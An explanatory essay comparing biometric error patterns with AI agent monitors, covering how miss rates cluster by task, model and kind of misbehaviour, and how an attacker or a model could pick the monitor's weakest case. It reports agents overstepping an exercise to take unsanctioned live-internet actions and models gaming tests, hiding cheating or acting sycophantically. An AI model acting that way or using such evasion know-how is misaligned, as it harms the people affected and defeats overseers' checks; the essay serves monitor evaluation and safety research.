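Even when errors are strongly concentrated, nearly everyone can have a low error rate. *Active Authentication of Keyboard Users* (2018) studied a system that recognised 736 people by how they typed. The average of the false accept and false reject rates was about 1%. Roughly two thirds of the people had a lower rate, and 22% had no errors. A minority raised the average, but only three people had an error rate above 10%.

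Systems that continuously check a person's identity, for instance from how they type or move their eyes, are the closest biometric parallel to a monitor that watches an agent throughout a task. In *Security Analysis of Behavioural Biometrics for Continuous Authentication*, Eberz (2018) points out that a system with a false accept rate of 10% may catch every intruder 90% of the time, and so detect each one eventually, or it may catch 90% of intruders immediately and never detect the other 10%.

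Eberz measures where a system falls between these extremes with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if errors are spread evenly and approaches 1 if a single case accounts for all of them. Monitor A, whose errors are spread evenly across tasks, would score 0, and the uneven monitor B would score 0.90. For false accepts, Eberz obtained 0.75 with a system that recognises people by how they use a touchscreen and 0.94 with one that tracks eye movements while people write. *SoK* (2025), a security review of systems that recognise people by their effect on Wi-Fi signals, found coefficients above 0.60 even in some models with excellent average error rates.

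A high coefficient can also be due to chance. Eberz recommends the measure partly because it does not depend on the average error rate or the size of the dataset. That is true of the formula, but it no longer holds when each error rate is estimated from only a few trials. In the earlier example of 50 equally hard tasks, the monitor would typically have a Gini coefficient of about 0.7, because most tasks would happen to show no misses.

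A higher Gini coefficient does not necessarily mean worse security either. When Eberz added pupil diameter to the other eye measurements, errors became rarer but more concentrated. In recordings from a single session, the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false accepts and false rejects are equally common) fell from 19.8% to 6.9%, while the Gini coefficient for false accepts rose from 0.77 to 0.92. The share of attacker-victim pairs in which the attacker got through every time fell from 9% to 2%, and it also fell in both sets of recordings made over longer periods. These results do not support the conclusion of *Evaluating behavioral biometrics for continuous authentication*, a 2017 conference paper that covers 16 datasets, that lowering the average error in this way can sometimes reduce security.

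Eberz argues that concentration may even be desirable for false rejects. If a system constantly rejects a few people but no one else, those people can use another method of identification and everyone else can work undisturbed.

### Goats, lambs and wolves in AI monitoring

The error each animal causes depends on what the system is for. When a system verifies identities, a lamb is a security risk because strangers can pass as that person. *Watchlist Risk Assessment* describes a border check that compares travellers with a list of wanted people. There, a lamb is an innocent traveller who resembles someone on the list and triggers a false alert. Applying the animal labels to AI monitors therefore requires stating the error as well as the animal.

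| Animal | Counterpart in AI monitoring | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Goat | An honest user, or an ordinary task, whose acceptable activity the monitor often flags | Wrongful flag |
| Lamb | A task or setting in which misbehaviour by many different models easily passes | Miss |
| Wolf | A model or kind of misbehaviour that passes in many different settings | Miss |

A security engineer who analyses malicious code all day might be a goat, because their normal work looks like an attack. The unchecked file edits that Ji and colleagues studied in Anthropic's coding tool resemble lambs, because misbehaviour could pass through them unseen. An agent whose actions look routine whatever it is doing would be a wolf. So would the most successful attack method in UK AISI's comparison, if it worked in task after task.

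The statistical tests also carry over. Suppose a developer has each of ten models misbehave five times in each of 20 tasks, producing 1,000 trajectories. The developer would look for lambs by ranking the tasks by the monitor's suspicion score within each model and checking whether the same tasks kept coming out lowest, and for wolves by ranking the models within each task. Every model can attempt every task, so the grid has no gaps and the ordinary Friedman test would work. Testing for goats would require several acceptable trajectories from each user or task. If a developer set a separate threshold for each model, as METR did, every model would have the same wrongful flag rate, so the rates would hide any goats among the models, though the scores would still reveal them.

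Dunstone and Yager's types may be even more useful here, because they separate problems that a different threshold can solve from those it can't. Suppose a monitor flags scores above 50. In one task, acceptable activity scores about 10 and misbehaviour about 40. Everything in this task looks harmless to the monitor, just as everyone compared with a chameleon looks like a match. The monitor misses all the misbehaviour, but a threshold of 25 for that task would catch it. A phantom would be a task in which even acceptable activity scores 60 and misbehaviour 90, so the monitor flags everything until the developer raises the threshold. In a worm task, acceptable activity tends to score higher than misbehaviour, so no threshold will help.

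Dunstone and Yager advise against individual thresholds in most large biometric systems, and two of their reasons also apply to AI monitors. First, setting a threshold for one person requires enough data from that person. Second, giving a lenient threshold to a "goat", a user whom the system often fails to recognise, makes that user an attractive target, because an impostor can get in with a lower score. Similarly, if a developer made the monitor more lenient towards a security engineer whom it kept flagging, an attacker would have a reason to take over that engineer's account. Dunstone and Yager consider thresholds for whole groups more manageable.

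The 75% figure in the 1998 study is for false rejects, the counterpart of wrongful flags. False accepts, the counterpart of misses, were less concentrated, so the study gives less support to worries about missed misbehaviour than the figure might suggest. The ninefold variation in the 1997 data is more relevant to those worries. If AI monitors behaved similarly, two developers could use the same monitor with the same wrongful flag rate, test it on different random samples of tasks, and report miss rates of 1% and 9%.

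*VeReMi* (2018) is one precedent outside biometrics for this kind of translation. It evaluates detectors for networks where vehicles exchange messages and some send false information, using a Gini index to measure how evenly a detector's errors fall across vehicles. It cautions that the index does not measure how high the error rates are, and that the results were not meaningful in simulations with few vehicles.

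### Where the comparison breaks

Speaker recognition relies on a template, the stored sample of one person's voice. An AI monitor has no such template for a task and instead judges a trajectory against instructions or training examples that describe misbehaviour in general. A new recording might fix a lamb's template that matches too many voices, but the developer of a monitor has nothing comparable to replace when misbehaviour passes easily in some task. The misbehaviour may pass because the monitor lacks information about, for example, which server holds the real customer data, or because the evidence never reaches it.

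The true answer is also less certain for agent monitors. In the 1998 study, the speaker in each recording was known, but whether an agent misbehaved is often a matter of judgement, as it was in the incident with the remote branches. Labelling errors can therefore look like monitor errors. Suppose a task has 10 trajectories with real misbehaviour and 90 without, and labellers wrongly mark nine of the 90 as misbehaviour. A perfect monitor would flag only the 10, so it would appear to miss nine of 19 cases, or 47%. If such ambiguity is common in one type of task and rare in others, that task will look like a lamb even though the monitor made no mistakes.

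A biometric system has a list of enrolled people, who are clearly distinct from one another. There is no such list of the tasks people might give an AI agent. Many of next month's tasks will be new, so they will not appear in any ranking of hard cases. Researchers also have to decide what counts as one task. Deleting old branches could be a task of its own or part of "tidying a code repository", and a high error rate on the first might not show up in the average for the second. A researcher who tries enough ways of dividing the data will eventually find a group that looks exceptionally hard by chance.

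People's voices change with age and illness, but a speaker who is a wolf this month will probably still be one next month. The wolves among AI agents may change faster, because a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the new model may misbehave in different ways or hide its misbehaviour better. The lambs may change too, since how easily misbehaviour in a task gets past the monitor depends partly on what the model does there. The monitor can change just as quickly, as Anthropic's did, so a list of hard cases for one version might not apply to the next.

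## The view that hard cases come from conditions and systems

Doddington and colleagues acknowledged that some speakers might be hard to recognise because of something else, such as the telephone. Several later researchers found that this kind of explanation is often right. A "difficult person" may be someone in a bad photograph, or someone whom one version of the software handles badly. If AI monitors are similar, a developer's list of hard tasks may really be a list of hard conditions, in which case restricting the tasks would not solve the problem.

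### The same people in different photographs

Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues built a face recognition test, the Good, the Bad, & the Ugly, from three sets of photograph pairs. At a false accept rate of 0.1%, a combination of leading algorithms recognised the person in 98% of genuine pairs in the easy set, 80% in the average set and 15% in the hard set. Each person had the same number of photographs in every set, so the gap can't be due to some people being harder to recognise than others. Because the sets differ in difficulty by design, the test shows how much the difficulty of recognising the same people can vary between photographs, but it doesn't measure how much it usually varies.

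In *Difficult imaging covariates or difficult subjects?*, Paone, Biswas and colleagues (2011) varied the conditions and checked which effects persisted. Controlled lighting and a smile consistently helped. The animal labels showed "very weak consistency", so a person who was a goat in one set of conditions often had a different label in another.

That result came from a single recognition system. In *Can Facial Uniqueness be Inferred from Impostor Scores?* (2013), researchers at the University of Twente tested four. They compared a photograph of each of 198 people with photographs of 2,242 others and used the similarity scores *S* to calculate how distinctive the person looked:

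(*S*max − *S*mean) / (*S*max − *S*min).

The value is low for a lamb-like face, which resembles many others. The researchers then repeated the calculation with a photograph from another session. If distinctiveness depended only on the person, the two sets of values would have a correlation near 1.

| System | Both photographs sharp and frontal | Second photograph heavily blurred | Second photograph from a surveillance angle |
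|---|---|---|---|
| FaceVACS | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| VeriLook | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Local Region PCA | 0.45 | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Cohort LDA | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.05 |

Even with two good photographs and the best system, one set of values explains less than half of the variation in the other. With a bad second photograph, the new ranking bears little resemblance to the original. Part of the instability comes from the formula, because one extreme score can shift the result. But Klare and Jain, who devised the measure, had reported a correlation of at least 0.92 on a database of police mugshots, so distinctiveness may be fairly stable when the photographs are consistent.

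### The same people with different software

An iris recognition system turns the texture of the eye into a string of bits called an iris code. In *The Biometric Menagerie*, Popescu-Bodorin, Balas and Motoc compared all the images in a database with one another 12 times, using two encoding methods, three code sizes and two rules for setting the threshold. In each test they found the top wolf, the image with the most false accepts, and the top goat, the image with the most false rejects.

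Seven different images ranked as the top wolf. One person's left eye produced the top goat at the smallest code size and the top wolf at the next size up, with the same encoder and threshold rule. Popescu-Bodorin and colleagues conclude that the categories depend on how engineers calibrate the system. They compare a wolf to a winning lottery number, which partly matches many tickets by chance. They would rather make the codes more discriminating than label people as goats or wolves.

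Their results are more consistent with some eyes being difficult in themselves than this suggests. The same image was the top goat in eight of the 12 tests, and they call the goat the most objective of the categories. They name only the top image in each test, so an image that slipped from first place to second would seem to have lost its label. Some of the settings were also far worse than others, with equal error rates from 0.06% to 4.1%, and probably nobody would deploy the worst.

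Other iris results give the labels less support. Petry (2015), in *The stability of the iris as a biometric modality*, describes an experiment by Paone and Flynn that used three matching algorithms and both eyes of each person. Almost all the weak subjects were weak for only one algorithm and in only one eye. Paone (2013), in *Liberating the Biometric Menagerie Through Score Normalization Improvements*, found that people changed category too often for the labels to be reliable for setting individual thresholds. Rescaling the scores did not make the labels stable, although one new rescaling method reduced errors.

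### Fingers that stay difficult

Fingerprints provide better evidence that some cases are hard whatever the system. Harvey (2019), in *Biometric quality and its impact on template ageing*, analysed 879 fingers from 358 people, using scans from 11 devices taken between 2006 and 2013. Harvey set the threshold of each usable device so that it rejected 5% of genuine attempts. Half of all false rejects came from 29 fingers. Of those 29, 28 were among the worst fingers on at least two devices, and the worst finger overall was among the worst on nine out of ten devices.

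The problem often affected more than one finger of the same person. The 29 fingers belonged to 21 people, eight of whom had two fingers on the list, whereas a random choice of 29 fingers would include about one such pair. Women supplied 23 of the 29, and everyone on the list was born in 1971 or earlier. The difficult fingers also produced poor images on nearly every device. Worn or less elastic skin may cause the poor images, so in this study a bad image and a difficult person are compatible explanations.

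False accepts followed a different pattern. About 1% of the pairings between different people's fingers produced half of the false accepts, but those pairings involved more than half of all the fingers. In the worst pairing, the devices mistook one man's left index finger for another's in 24% of comparisons. Much of the difficulty came from particular combinations of people, although Harvey notes that a stricter definition would make the groups of lambs and wolves smaller.

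Persistently difficult fingers also seem to be rare. Petry cites a study of 6,000 people in which fewer than 0.2% had fingers that were hard to match a quarter of the time.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one:

- Error rates differ now: the system in use makes more errors on some cases than on others.
- The same cases would stay hard under another system.
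- The cause lies in the case itself.

The 1998 speaker study supports the claim that error rates differ. The most obvious conditions, such as microphone type, can't easily explain its results because the researchers held them constant. But the tests for lambs and wolves used a single system, so they can't show whether another system would have had trouble with the same voices.

In *Biometric zoos*, Teli, Beveridge and colleagues (2011) set out to test whether a person who is a goat for algorithm A on data set X is also a goat for algorithm B on data set Y. Hard cases seem mostly to carry over in Harvey's fingerprint data, at least across devices, but mostly not in Paone and Flynn's iris data.

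A case may be hard for every available system because the systems share a flaw. Harvey suggests that matching algorithms might work best for young men if developers trained them mainly on forensic databases. Several devices could then fail on the same older women because the devices' software had the same gap in its training.

A label can be useful without meeting all these standards. If a company's only monitor misses 40% of misbehaviour in some task, an attacker can exploit that weakness even if a different monitor would have caught the misbehaviour. But an unstable label is a poor basis for a permanent policy.

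### Choosing a remedy for an AI monitor

According to Petry, many of the phantoms in Dunstone and Yager's iris data were wearing glasses. Asking people to take off their glasses is simpler than setting a special threshold for each of them. For an AI monitor, a condition is similarly something the developer could change without changing the task, such as the length of the transcript or whether it includes the agent's chain of thought.

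If a monitor misses misbehaviour because transcripts are very long, the developer can split them up or switch to a monitor that handles long transcripts better. If the monitor lacks the agent's reasoning text, the developer can supply it, but the agent might then use it to persuade the monitor. Anthropic leaves it out for this reason. If the task itself makes misbehaviour hard to detect, these changes will not help much, and the developer has to restrict what the agent may do on that task or have a person check the work.

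A developer who misdiagnoses why a monitor fails may choose the wrong fix. Suppose a monitor does badly on database migrations only because they produce long transcripts. If the developer bans agents from migrations, useful work is lost, and the monitor will still do badly on long transcripts from other tasks.

Missed actions may also have more than one cause. In Ji and colleagues' test of Anthropic's coding monitor, sending every action to the monitor would not have been enough, because even among the actions it evaluated, it missed most of those it should have blocked.

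### An experiment to separate the causes

In records of ordinary use, it is hard to separate the effect of a task from the effect of the conditions that usually come with it. A crossed experiment, in which every monitor scores every task under every condition, could separate them.

Suppose a developer collects 50 misbehaving trajectories in each of 30 tasks, using several models as the agent. The developer makes four versions of each trajectory, with or without the reasoning text and either at the original length or padded with several hundred harmless steps. Four monitors each score all 6,000 transcripts twice. To make the monitors comparable, the developer also prepares acceptable trajectories from the same tasks in the same four versions, and sets the thresholds so that all four monitors wrongly flag the same share of them overall.

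Part of the results might look like this, with invented miss rates for two of the monitors at the original length:

| Task | Monitor C, with reasoning | Monitor C, without reasoning | Monitor D, with reasoning | Monitor D, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing documentation | 0% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Tidying a code repository | 2% | 30% | 2% | 28% |
| Configuring servers | 34% | 36% | 2% | 4% |
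| Tuning a spam filter | 38% | 40% | 36% | 40% |

A developer who tested only Monitor C, without reasoning text, would see three hard tasks with miss rates between 30% and 40%. The other columns show that each needs a different remedy. For the code repository, the developer should supply the reasoning text. Server configuration is hard only for Monitor C, so the developer should use Monitor D for that task. The spam filter is hard for both monitors under both conditions, which makes it the best candidate for restrictions or human checks.

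Miss rates discard some information, so the developer would also analyse the suspicion scores, after putting the monitors on a common scale. A statistical model can divide each score into parts:

score = overall average + task + monitor + condition + combinations of these + trajectory + rerun noise.

If the task part varies a lot, some tasks are hard whichever monitor and condition the developer chooses. The combinations cover difficulties that arise when a particular monitor is used on a particular task, such as Monitor C's trouble with servers. The model behind the agent could be another factor, since one model's misbehaviour may be hard to spot only in certain tasks.

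Both kinds of repetition are necessary. With only one trajectory per task, a single well-hidden act would make the whole task look hard. Scoring each transcript twice measures the monitor's own randomness, which could otherwise look like a difference between trajectories.

The experiment can't fully establish that the cause lies in the task. Monitors C and D might fail on the same tasks because they are similar, perhaps with a shared gap in their training, as Harvey suspected of fingerprint software. To check, the developer could give the same transcripts to a human expert who knows the spam filter well and has plenty of time. If the expert catches what both monitors miss, the transcripts contain enough evidence, and a better monitor might be able to use it. If the expert misses it too, the transcripts may not contain enough evidence, and the developer has to collect more or limit what the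 agent can do.

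## The view that only the weakest case matters

Someone who wants to get misbehaviour past a monitor can avoid the tasks where it works well and use the one where it works worst. On this view, the risk therefore depends on the highest miss rate the attacker can find, however low the average is. The attacker has little reason to care whether the weakness comes from, for example, long transcripts or one version of the software, as long as it lasts until the attack.

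This argument is old in computer security. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, describes a traditional threat model in which one attacker keeps trying different attacks on one user until one works or none are left. Blocking 99 of 100 attacks achieves nothing against such an attacker. A textbook that Herley cites gives the name Principle of Easiest Penetration to the idea that an intruder will use any available way in.

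### The wolf attack probability

The false accept rate averages over impostors who simply present their own voice, face or finger. Inuma, Otsuka and Imai (2009), in *Theoretical framework for constructing matching algorithms in biometric authentication systems*, call this assumption far from reality, because a real attacker would look for something better. Une, Otsuka and Imai (2007), in *Wolf Attack Probability*, had already proposed a measure for that situation. The wolf attack probability (WAP) is the largest average acceptance that any one input achieves across users. If *s* is an input and *t* is a user's stored template, the two measures are

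false accept rate = average over *s* of [average over *t* of Pr(*s* matches *t*)]

WAP = maximum over *s* of [average over *t* of Pr(*s* matches *t*)].

In the false accept rate, *s* ranges only over samples from real people, while in the WAP it ranges over every possible input, including artificial ones, so a wolf need not be a person. The WAP is never lower than the false accept rate.

The WAP can be far higher. Une and colleagues analysed a fingerprint algorithm that compares minutiae, the points where ridges end or split. Each stored print has 40 minutiae, each with one of 400 positions and one of four directions, and the algorithm accepts an input that matches at least 25 of them. A random forgery with 40 minutiae has about a one in 10³³ chance (2⁻¹¹¹) of being accepted. A forgery with a minutia in all 400 positions matches every stored position, so only the directions are left to chance,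 and its chance rises to about one in two million (2⁻²¹). If the algorithm required only ten matches, this forgery would succeed more than half the time. Earlier researchers had pointed out that the system could reject such a crowded print, so the WAP depends on which inputs the system will consider.

Une and colleagues found a "universal wolf", an input that matches everyone, for an algorithm that compares finger-vein patterns. The algorithm labels each pixel as vein, background or ambiguous, and counts a mismatch only where one image has vein and the other has background. An image containing only ambiguous pixels therefore never mismatches, whatever the threshold. They did not find a universal wolf for the whole system, which must first extract the pattern from a picture of a finger. A safety monitor that treated every unclear step as harmless would have a similar flaw.

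### What the attacker can choose

The WAP assumes that the attacker knows the matching algorithm completely but knows nothing about the victim's sample. The attacker can choose the best input, but the WAP averages that input's success over users. An attacker who could also choose the easiest victim would succeed more often than the WAP indicates.

The same distinction applies to AI monitors. Suppose a company uses three AI models as agents in three settings, and its monitor has these hypothetical miss rates:

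| | Coding | Web browsing | Email | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Model Q | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Model R | 1% | 29% | 1% | 10.3% |
| Average | 1% | 10.3% | 1% | 4.1% |

If misbehaviour is equally common in all nine cells, the monitor misses 4.1% of it. A supplier who has tampered with Model R can't choose where the company uses it, and gets 10.3% of the misbehaviour past the monitor. This worst-row figure corresponds to the WAP, with models in place of inputs and settings in place of users. Someone who plants instructions on a web page controls the setting but not which model reads the page, and also succeeds 10.3% of the time. A malicious employee who can choose both the model and the setting succeeds 29% of the time.

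"The weakest case" can therefore mean a model, a setting or a combination of the two. A developer who tests each model across all settings would report a worst miss rate of 10.3%, which badly understates the threat from the employee.

### A safety case built on cautious assumptions

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) sketch one for a hypothetical AI assistant that novices might use to cause large-scale harm. Its safeguards include refusal training, classifiers that block harmful requests and answers, and account bans. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and the developer pays a red team to try to defeat the safeguards and get the assistant to fulfil them.

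Several choices are meant to make the risk estimate too high rather than too low. The red team's members are more skilled on average than the novices they stand in for, and they know at least as much about the safeguards. They may start with the easiest requests, whereas a real novice would have to follow the order of an actual plan. The red team also keeps searching after release, including on black markets where people sell ways around safeguards, and the developer has a month to respond if the estimated risk is heading above the limit. To check whether responding within a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the limit.

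Despite this caution, the safety case is based on how long people take to get requests through, not on the assumption that an attacker already knows the weakest request. Suppose a novice with an unprotected assistant would need 60 days and 120 requests to reach a certain chance of success. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 90 days, the novice reaches the same chance only after 150 days, and many novices would have given up by then. The expected harm is the number of attempts, times the damage from a success, times the probability of success averaged over how long people persist. The more time a weak spot saves attackers, the more it raises this estimate.

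The method has limits that matter for the security argument. It covers novices, so a skilled group might find weaknesses that the red team did not. It also suits harms that take weeks of requests, and Clymer and colleagues leave open what to do about harms that take only a few requests, for which a month would be too slow. They also warn that evaluations with too many cautious assumptions risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

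### A maximum nobody can measure

Une and colleagues could calculate a maximum for fingerprints because the algorithm was a short formula and its inputs were points on a grid. A language-model monitor's input is free text, and nobody can list all the tasks an agent might do or all the ways it might misbehave. However cases are defined, the worst true miss rate among those tested is only a lower bound on the worst rate overall. The highest measured rate isn't a reliable lower bound, because it may be high by chance when each case has few trajectories.

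This gives developers a reason not to test thoroughly. Adding harder test cases can raise the worst miss rate a developer finds but can never lower it, so a developer who searches thoroughly may report a worse figure than a careless competitor with the same monitor. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, UK AISI researchers Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found that one monitor's miss rate depended heavily on the test cases. They consider it an open problem how to justify calling this kind of worst-case test conservative.

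### The price in wrongful flags

Even if the developer knows the weakest case, lowering the threshold to fix it can cause many more wrongful flags. In the example above, suppose the monitor wrongly flags 1% of acceptable activity, and that scores for acceptable activity and for misbehaviour in each cell follow bell curves of the same width. To reduce the miss rate for Model R's web browsing from 29% to 1%, the developer would have to lower the threshold until the monitor wrongly flagged 29% of acceptable activity. In the other eight cells, the miss rate would fall from 1% to about 0.002%, an improvement few developers would think worth the interruptions.

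Setting a separate threshold for each case causes fewer wrongful flags than lowering one shared threshold. If acceptable activity is spread evenly over the nine cells, lowering the threshold only for Model R's web browsing would raise the overall wrongful flag rate to 4.1%.

Inuma and colleagues extend this idea in biometrics by setting a separate threshold for every input. Suppose a system accepts an input whose distance from the stored template is below 0.44, and two inputs are each 0.5 away from the templates on average. If the distances follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for the first input and 0.05 for the second, the system accepts the first about 0.13% of the time and the second about 11.5%. Lowering the second input's threshold to 0.35 reduces its acceptance rate to about 0.13% too. With such thresholds, every input has the same chance of acceptance, so no input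 is a wolf and the WAP equals the average.

The proof assumes that the system has the distribution of distances for every input. Inuma and colleagues acknowledge that obtaining this may be difficult in practice, and that more accurate estimates reduce efficiency. For an AI monitor, the developer would need to know what scores misbehaviour receives in each case, including cases that nobody has thought of.

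### Weak cases that are hard to find

The security argument also assumes that the attacker can find the weak case. Herley points out that most internet users ignore most security advice yet escape regular harm, which would be impossible if every weakness attracted a determined attacker. With two billion users and even two million attackers, there would be 1,000 users for each attacker. Attackers who want money must also cover their costs, including the cost of finding good targets. If one user in 10,000 is worth attacking and an attacker needs one success in 20 to make a profit, the attacker must find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among everyone else.

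*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose password is their dog's name. An attacker who guessed it might get into one account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

This reasoning only partly applies to monitors. Herley's users are safe largely because there are so many of them, whereas all the attackers who use one developer's AI system may face the same monitor. Once someone publishes a weak case, everyone else can use it with almost no effort. Herley accepts that the traditional model applies when attacks cost nothing or the prize is unlimited, and someone planning a catastrophe may be willing to spend a great deal on finding a weak case.

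Even so, searching for the weak cell takes extra attempts and risks detection when the attacker has to search on the monitor itself. In the nine-cell example, an attacker who picks a cell at random each time needs about 24 attempts on average to succeed once, while one who knows the weak cell needs three or four. If the developer bans an account after three flagged attempts, and attempts are independent, the first attacker has a 12% chance of getting anything through before the ban, and the second has a 64% chance. Keeping secret which tasks are hard therefore helps, but only until someone reveals them or an attacker opens enough new accounts.

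An attacker might avoid the bans by searching for weaknesses on a different system, if weaknesses carried over between systems. In face recognition they seem to carry over poorly. In *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022) examined artificial faces that other researchers had designed to match many people at once. On recognition models they weren't designed for, the faces did about as well as ordinary impostors, and at strict thresholds they matched at most 0.31% of people on average.

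### Misbehaviour that nobody planned

Much of what a monitor should catch involves no attacker. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* describes a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026 that UK AISI ran 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, or 8%, an agent overstepped its assigned task and took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations.

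For accidental misbehaviour, the developer needs to know how often each case comes up. Suppose Model R's web browsing accounts for only 1% of the company's accidental misbehaviour. Out of 1,000 such acts, the monitor would miss about three in that cell and ten in all the others. Lowering the weak cell's miss rate to 1% would prevent about three misses, while halving the miss rate everywhere else would prevent about five. A developer who looked only at the worst cell would choose the less useful improvement. Halving the other rates would make no difference against the malicious employee, however.

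Accidents and attacks are sometimes hard to tell apart. An agent that is blocked and tries another route may end up in a weak case without intending to evade the monitor, as may have happened with the unchecked file edits in Ji and colleagues' test. UK AISI warns that more capable models could put more effort into concealing that they have cheated on a test. Such a model could itself act as an attacker, choosing actions because the monitor tends to miss them.

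Most developers will face some mixture of the two. If a share *λ* of misbehaviour comes from someone who knows the weak cell and the rest is spread evenly over all nine, the monitor's overall miss rate is

(1 − *λ*) × 4.1% + *λ* × 29%.

With *λ* at 10%, this comes to 6.6%. The attackers would account for about 44% of the misses, and a larger share of the harm if their acts were more damaging than accidents. The developer can't measure *λ* by testing the monitor, and would have to estimate it from past incidents and how easily an outsider could discover the weak cell.

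## Do monitors fail unevenly across tasks, misbehaviours and models?

Real monitors fail unevenly. In published tests, miss rates differ widely between kinds of misbehaviour, and results also vary with the model being monitored. The evidence on individual tasks is weaker, because many tests have too few examples of each task to show whether a monitor did badly because the task was hard or by chance.

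### Kinds of misbehaviour

The benchmark by Yang and colleagues covers three kinds of misbehaviour. It pairs 1,505 misbehaving responses with acceptable responses to the same requests, making 3,010 in all. They used 22 language models as monitors and asked each for a yes-or-no judgement.

| Kind of misbehaviour | Responses | Example | Source of the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and permission violations | 1,172 | Writing insecure code | Existing datasets with a better and a worse response to each request |
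| Sycophancy and bias | 962 | Giving a wrong answer because the prompt hints at it | Questions that a model answered correctly until a misleading cue appeared |
| Specification gaming | 876 | Exploiting a loophole to look successful without doing the task | Tasks with a loophole, where two experts agreed that the model had exploited it |

Monitors' overall miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Monitors that missed less tended to flag more acceptable responses, but the correlation was only −0.54, so this trade-off explains less than a third of the variation between monitors. Some monitors both missed less and flagged fewer acceptable responses than others.

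Monitors missed safety and permission violations least often, particularly when the prompt told them to quote evidence for each flag, but that instruction also led to many more wrongful flags. They missed a lot of sycophancy but rarely flagged an acceptable response as sycophantic. Asking for evidence helped little with sycophancy, perhaps because the signs of influence are spread across a whole response and no single passage proves it. For specification gaming, the rates of misses and wrongful flags were both moderate on average but varied greatly between monitors.

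This does not necessarily mean that monitors are worse at recognising sycophancy, since they may only have a higher threshold for flagging it. For example, a monitor might miss 10% of violations and wrongly flag 30% of the acceptable responses paired with them, but miss 60% of sycophantic responses and wrongly flag only 2% of their acceptable pairs. If its suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width, the monitor separates violations from acceptable responses equally well in both groups, and only its threshold differs.

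Even so, a developer can't simply set a different threshold for each kind of misbehaviour. The developer often knows the task before the monitor runs, but nobody knows in advance whether a response will be sycophantic or insecure. The developer could instead run a separate check for each kind, but the wrongful flags would add up. Three checks that each wrongly flag 2% of acceptable activity could together flag as much as 6%.

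How Yang and colleagues built the pairs may also exaggerate the contrast. For harmful requests, they took the labels from people's judgements of which of two responses was better. The better response may still be harmful, so some flags counted as wrong could be right. For sycophancy, the label depends on how the model answered before the cue appeared, and the monitor doesn't see that answer. A model that gives in to a misleading cue on a hard mathematics problem can look as if it made an honest mistake. Some missed sycophancy may therefore come from missing evidence, which a better monitor could not fix.

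### Training on known misbehaviour

Yang and colleagues also trained their own monitors, and the training made the monitors' error rates more uneven. They started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-source model that missed 59% of the insecure code in their test. After training on other examples of insecure code, it missed none and wrongly flagged only 3% of the secure code, but its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose to 86%.

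The trained monitor resembles the hypothetical monitor B, which failed badly in a few tasks and almost never elsewhere. If 95% of an agent's misbehaviour were insecure code and 5% were specification gaming, the trained monitor's average miss rate would be

(0.95 × 0%) + (0.05 × 86%) = 4.3%,

and every miss would be specification gaming. A developer who tested it only on insecure code would report a miss rate of zero.

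When Yang and colleagues instead trained the model on sycophantic answers to questions, it missed little misbehaviour in almost every category, but only because it flagged most of what it was given. Its wrongful flag rate was between 64% and 93%. On the combined measure from *Monitoring Monitorability*, where flipping a coin would score 0.25, the trained monitor could score at most 0.36 in its best category and 0.07 in its worst.

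Training on the full set of 153,581 examples reduced wrongful flags and improved results on violations. But the miss rate on unfamiliar specification gaming rose from 49% before any training to 70%. A larger Qwen model showed the same pattern. Both models are small by current standards, and a monitor built on a leading model might generalise better.

Monitors already in use are hard to test on unfamiliar kinds of failure, because testers rarely know what the training data included. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by training new monitors on a dataset with every example of seven kinds of failure removed. It then tests the monitors on seven sets of conversations, one for each kind.

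With this design, a tester can be confident that the misbehaviour is unfamiliar to the monitor, but not that unfamiliarity causes the misses, since some of the seven failures may be hard to spot anyway. To find out, a researcher could train a second monitor on data that still includes the seven failures. If only the first monitor misses a failure, the gap in its training data is the likely cause, and more examples should help. If both miss it, the developer needs a different remedy.

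The benchmark also tests detectors that look for unfamiliar inputs, whether or not the content looks bad. They could catch misbehaviour that nobody anticipated, but ordinary work can be unfamiliar too. If a developer treated every unfamiliar trajectory as suspicious, false alarms would probably concentrate on unusual tasks.

### Individual tasks

Differences in average miss rates between kinds of misbehaviour don't show whether particular tasks within each kind are hard for monitors. The benchmark by Yang and colleagues has only one misbehaving response per request, so a given monitor's measured miss rate on any request is either 0% or 100%. If a monitor misses 60% of sycophancy, one response per request can't show whether it has a 60% chance of missing it on every request or is certain to miss it on six requests out of ten.

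OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the company's summary of *Monitoring Monitorability*, looks more closely at individual tasks. OpenAI built 13 evaluations, with 24 test environments in total, using three designs. In the first, researchers change something in the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed. In the second, the model solves problems that have only a few possible routes to a solution, and the monitor has to identify which route the model took. In the third, the model's outputs have a property that researchers can measure, such as whether code cheats its tests, and the monitor has to predict that property.

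OpenAI found that monitors could usually tell what its models were doing, though this varied somewhat between groups of evaluations. Monitors did very poorly in one environment, Scruples, which tests whether they can spot reasoning about sycophancy.

The agreement with Yang and colleagues adds some support, because the two teams used different data and different tests. But the evidence still comes from only a few datasets. Scruples is one environment, and Yang and colleagues studied only sycophancy triggered by an explicit cue. Other kinds of sycophancy, such as flattering a user whose opinions the model has guessed, might be easier or harder to detect.

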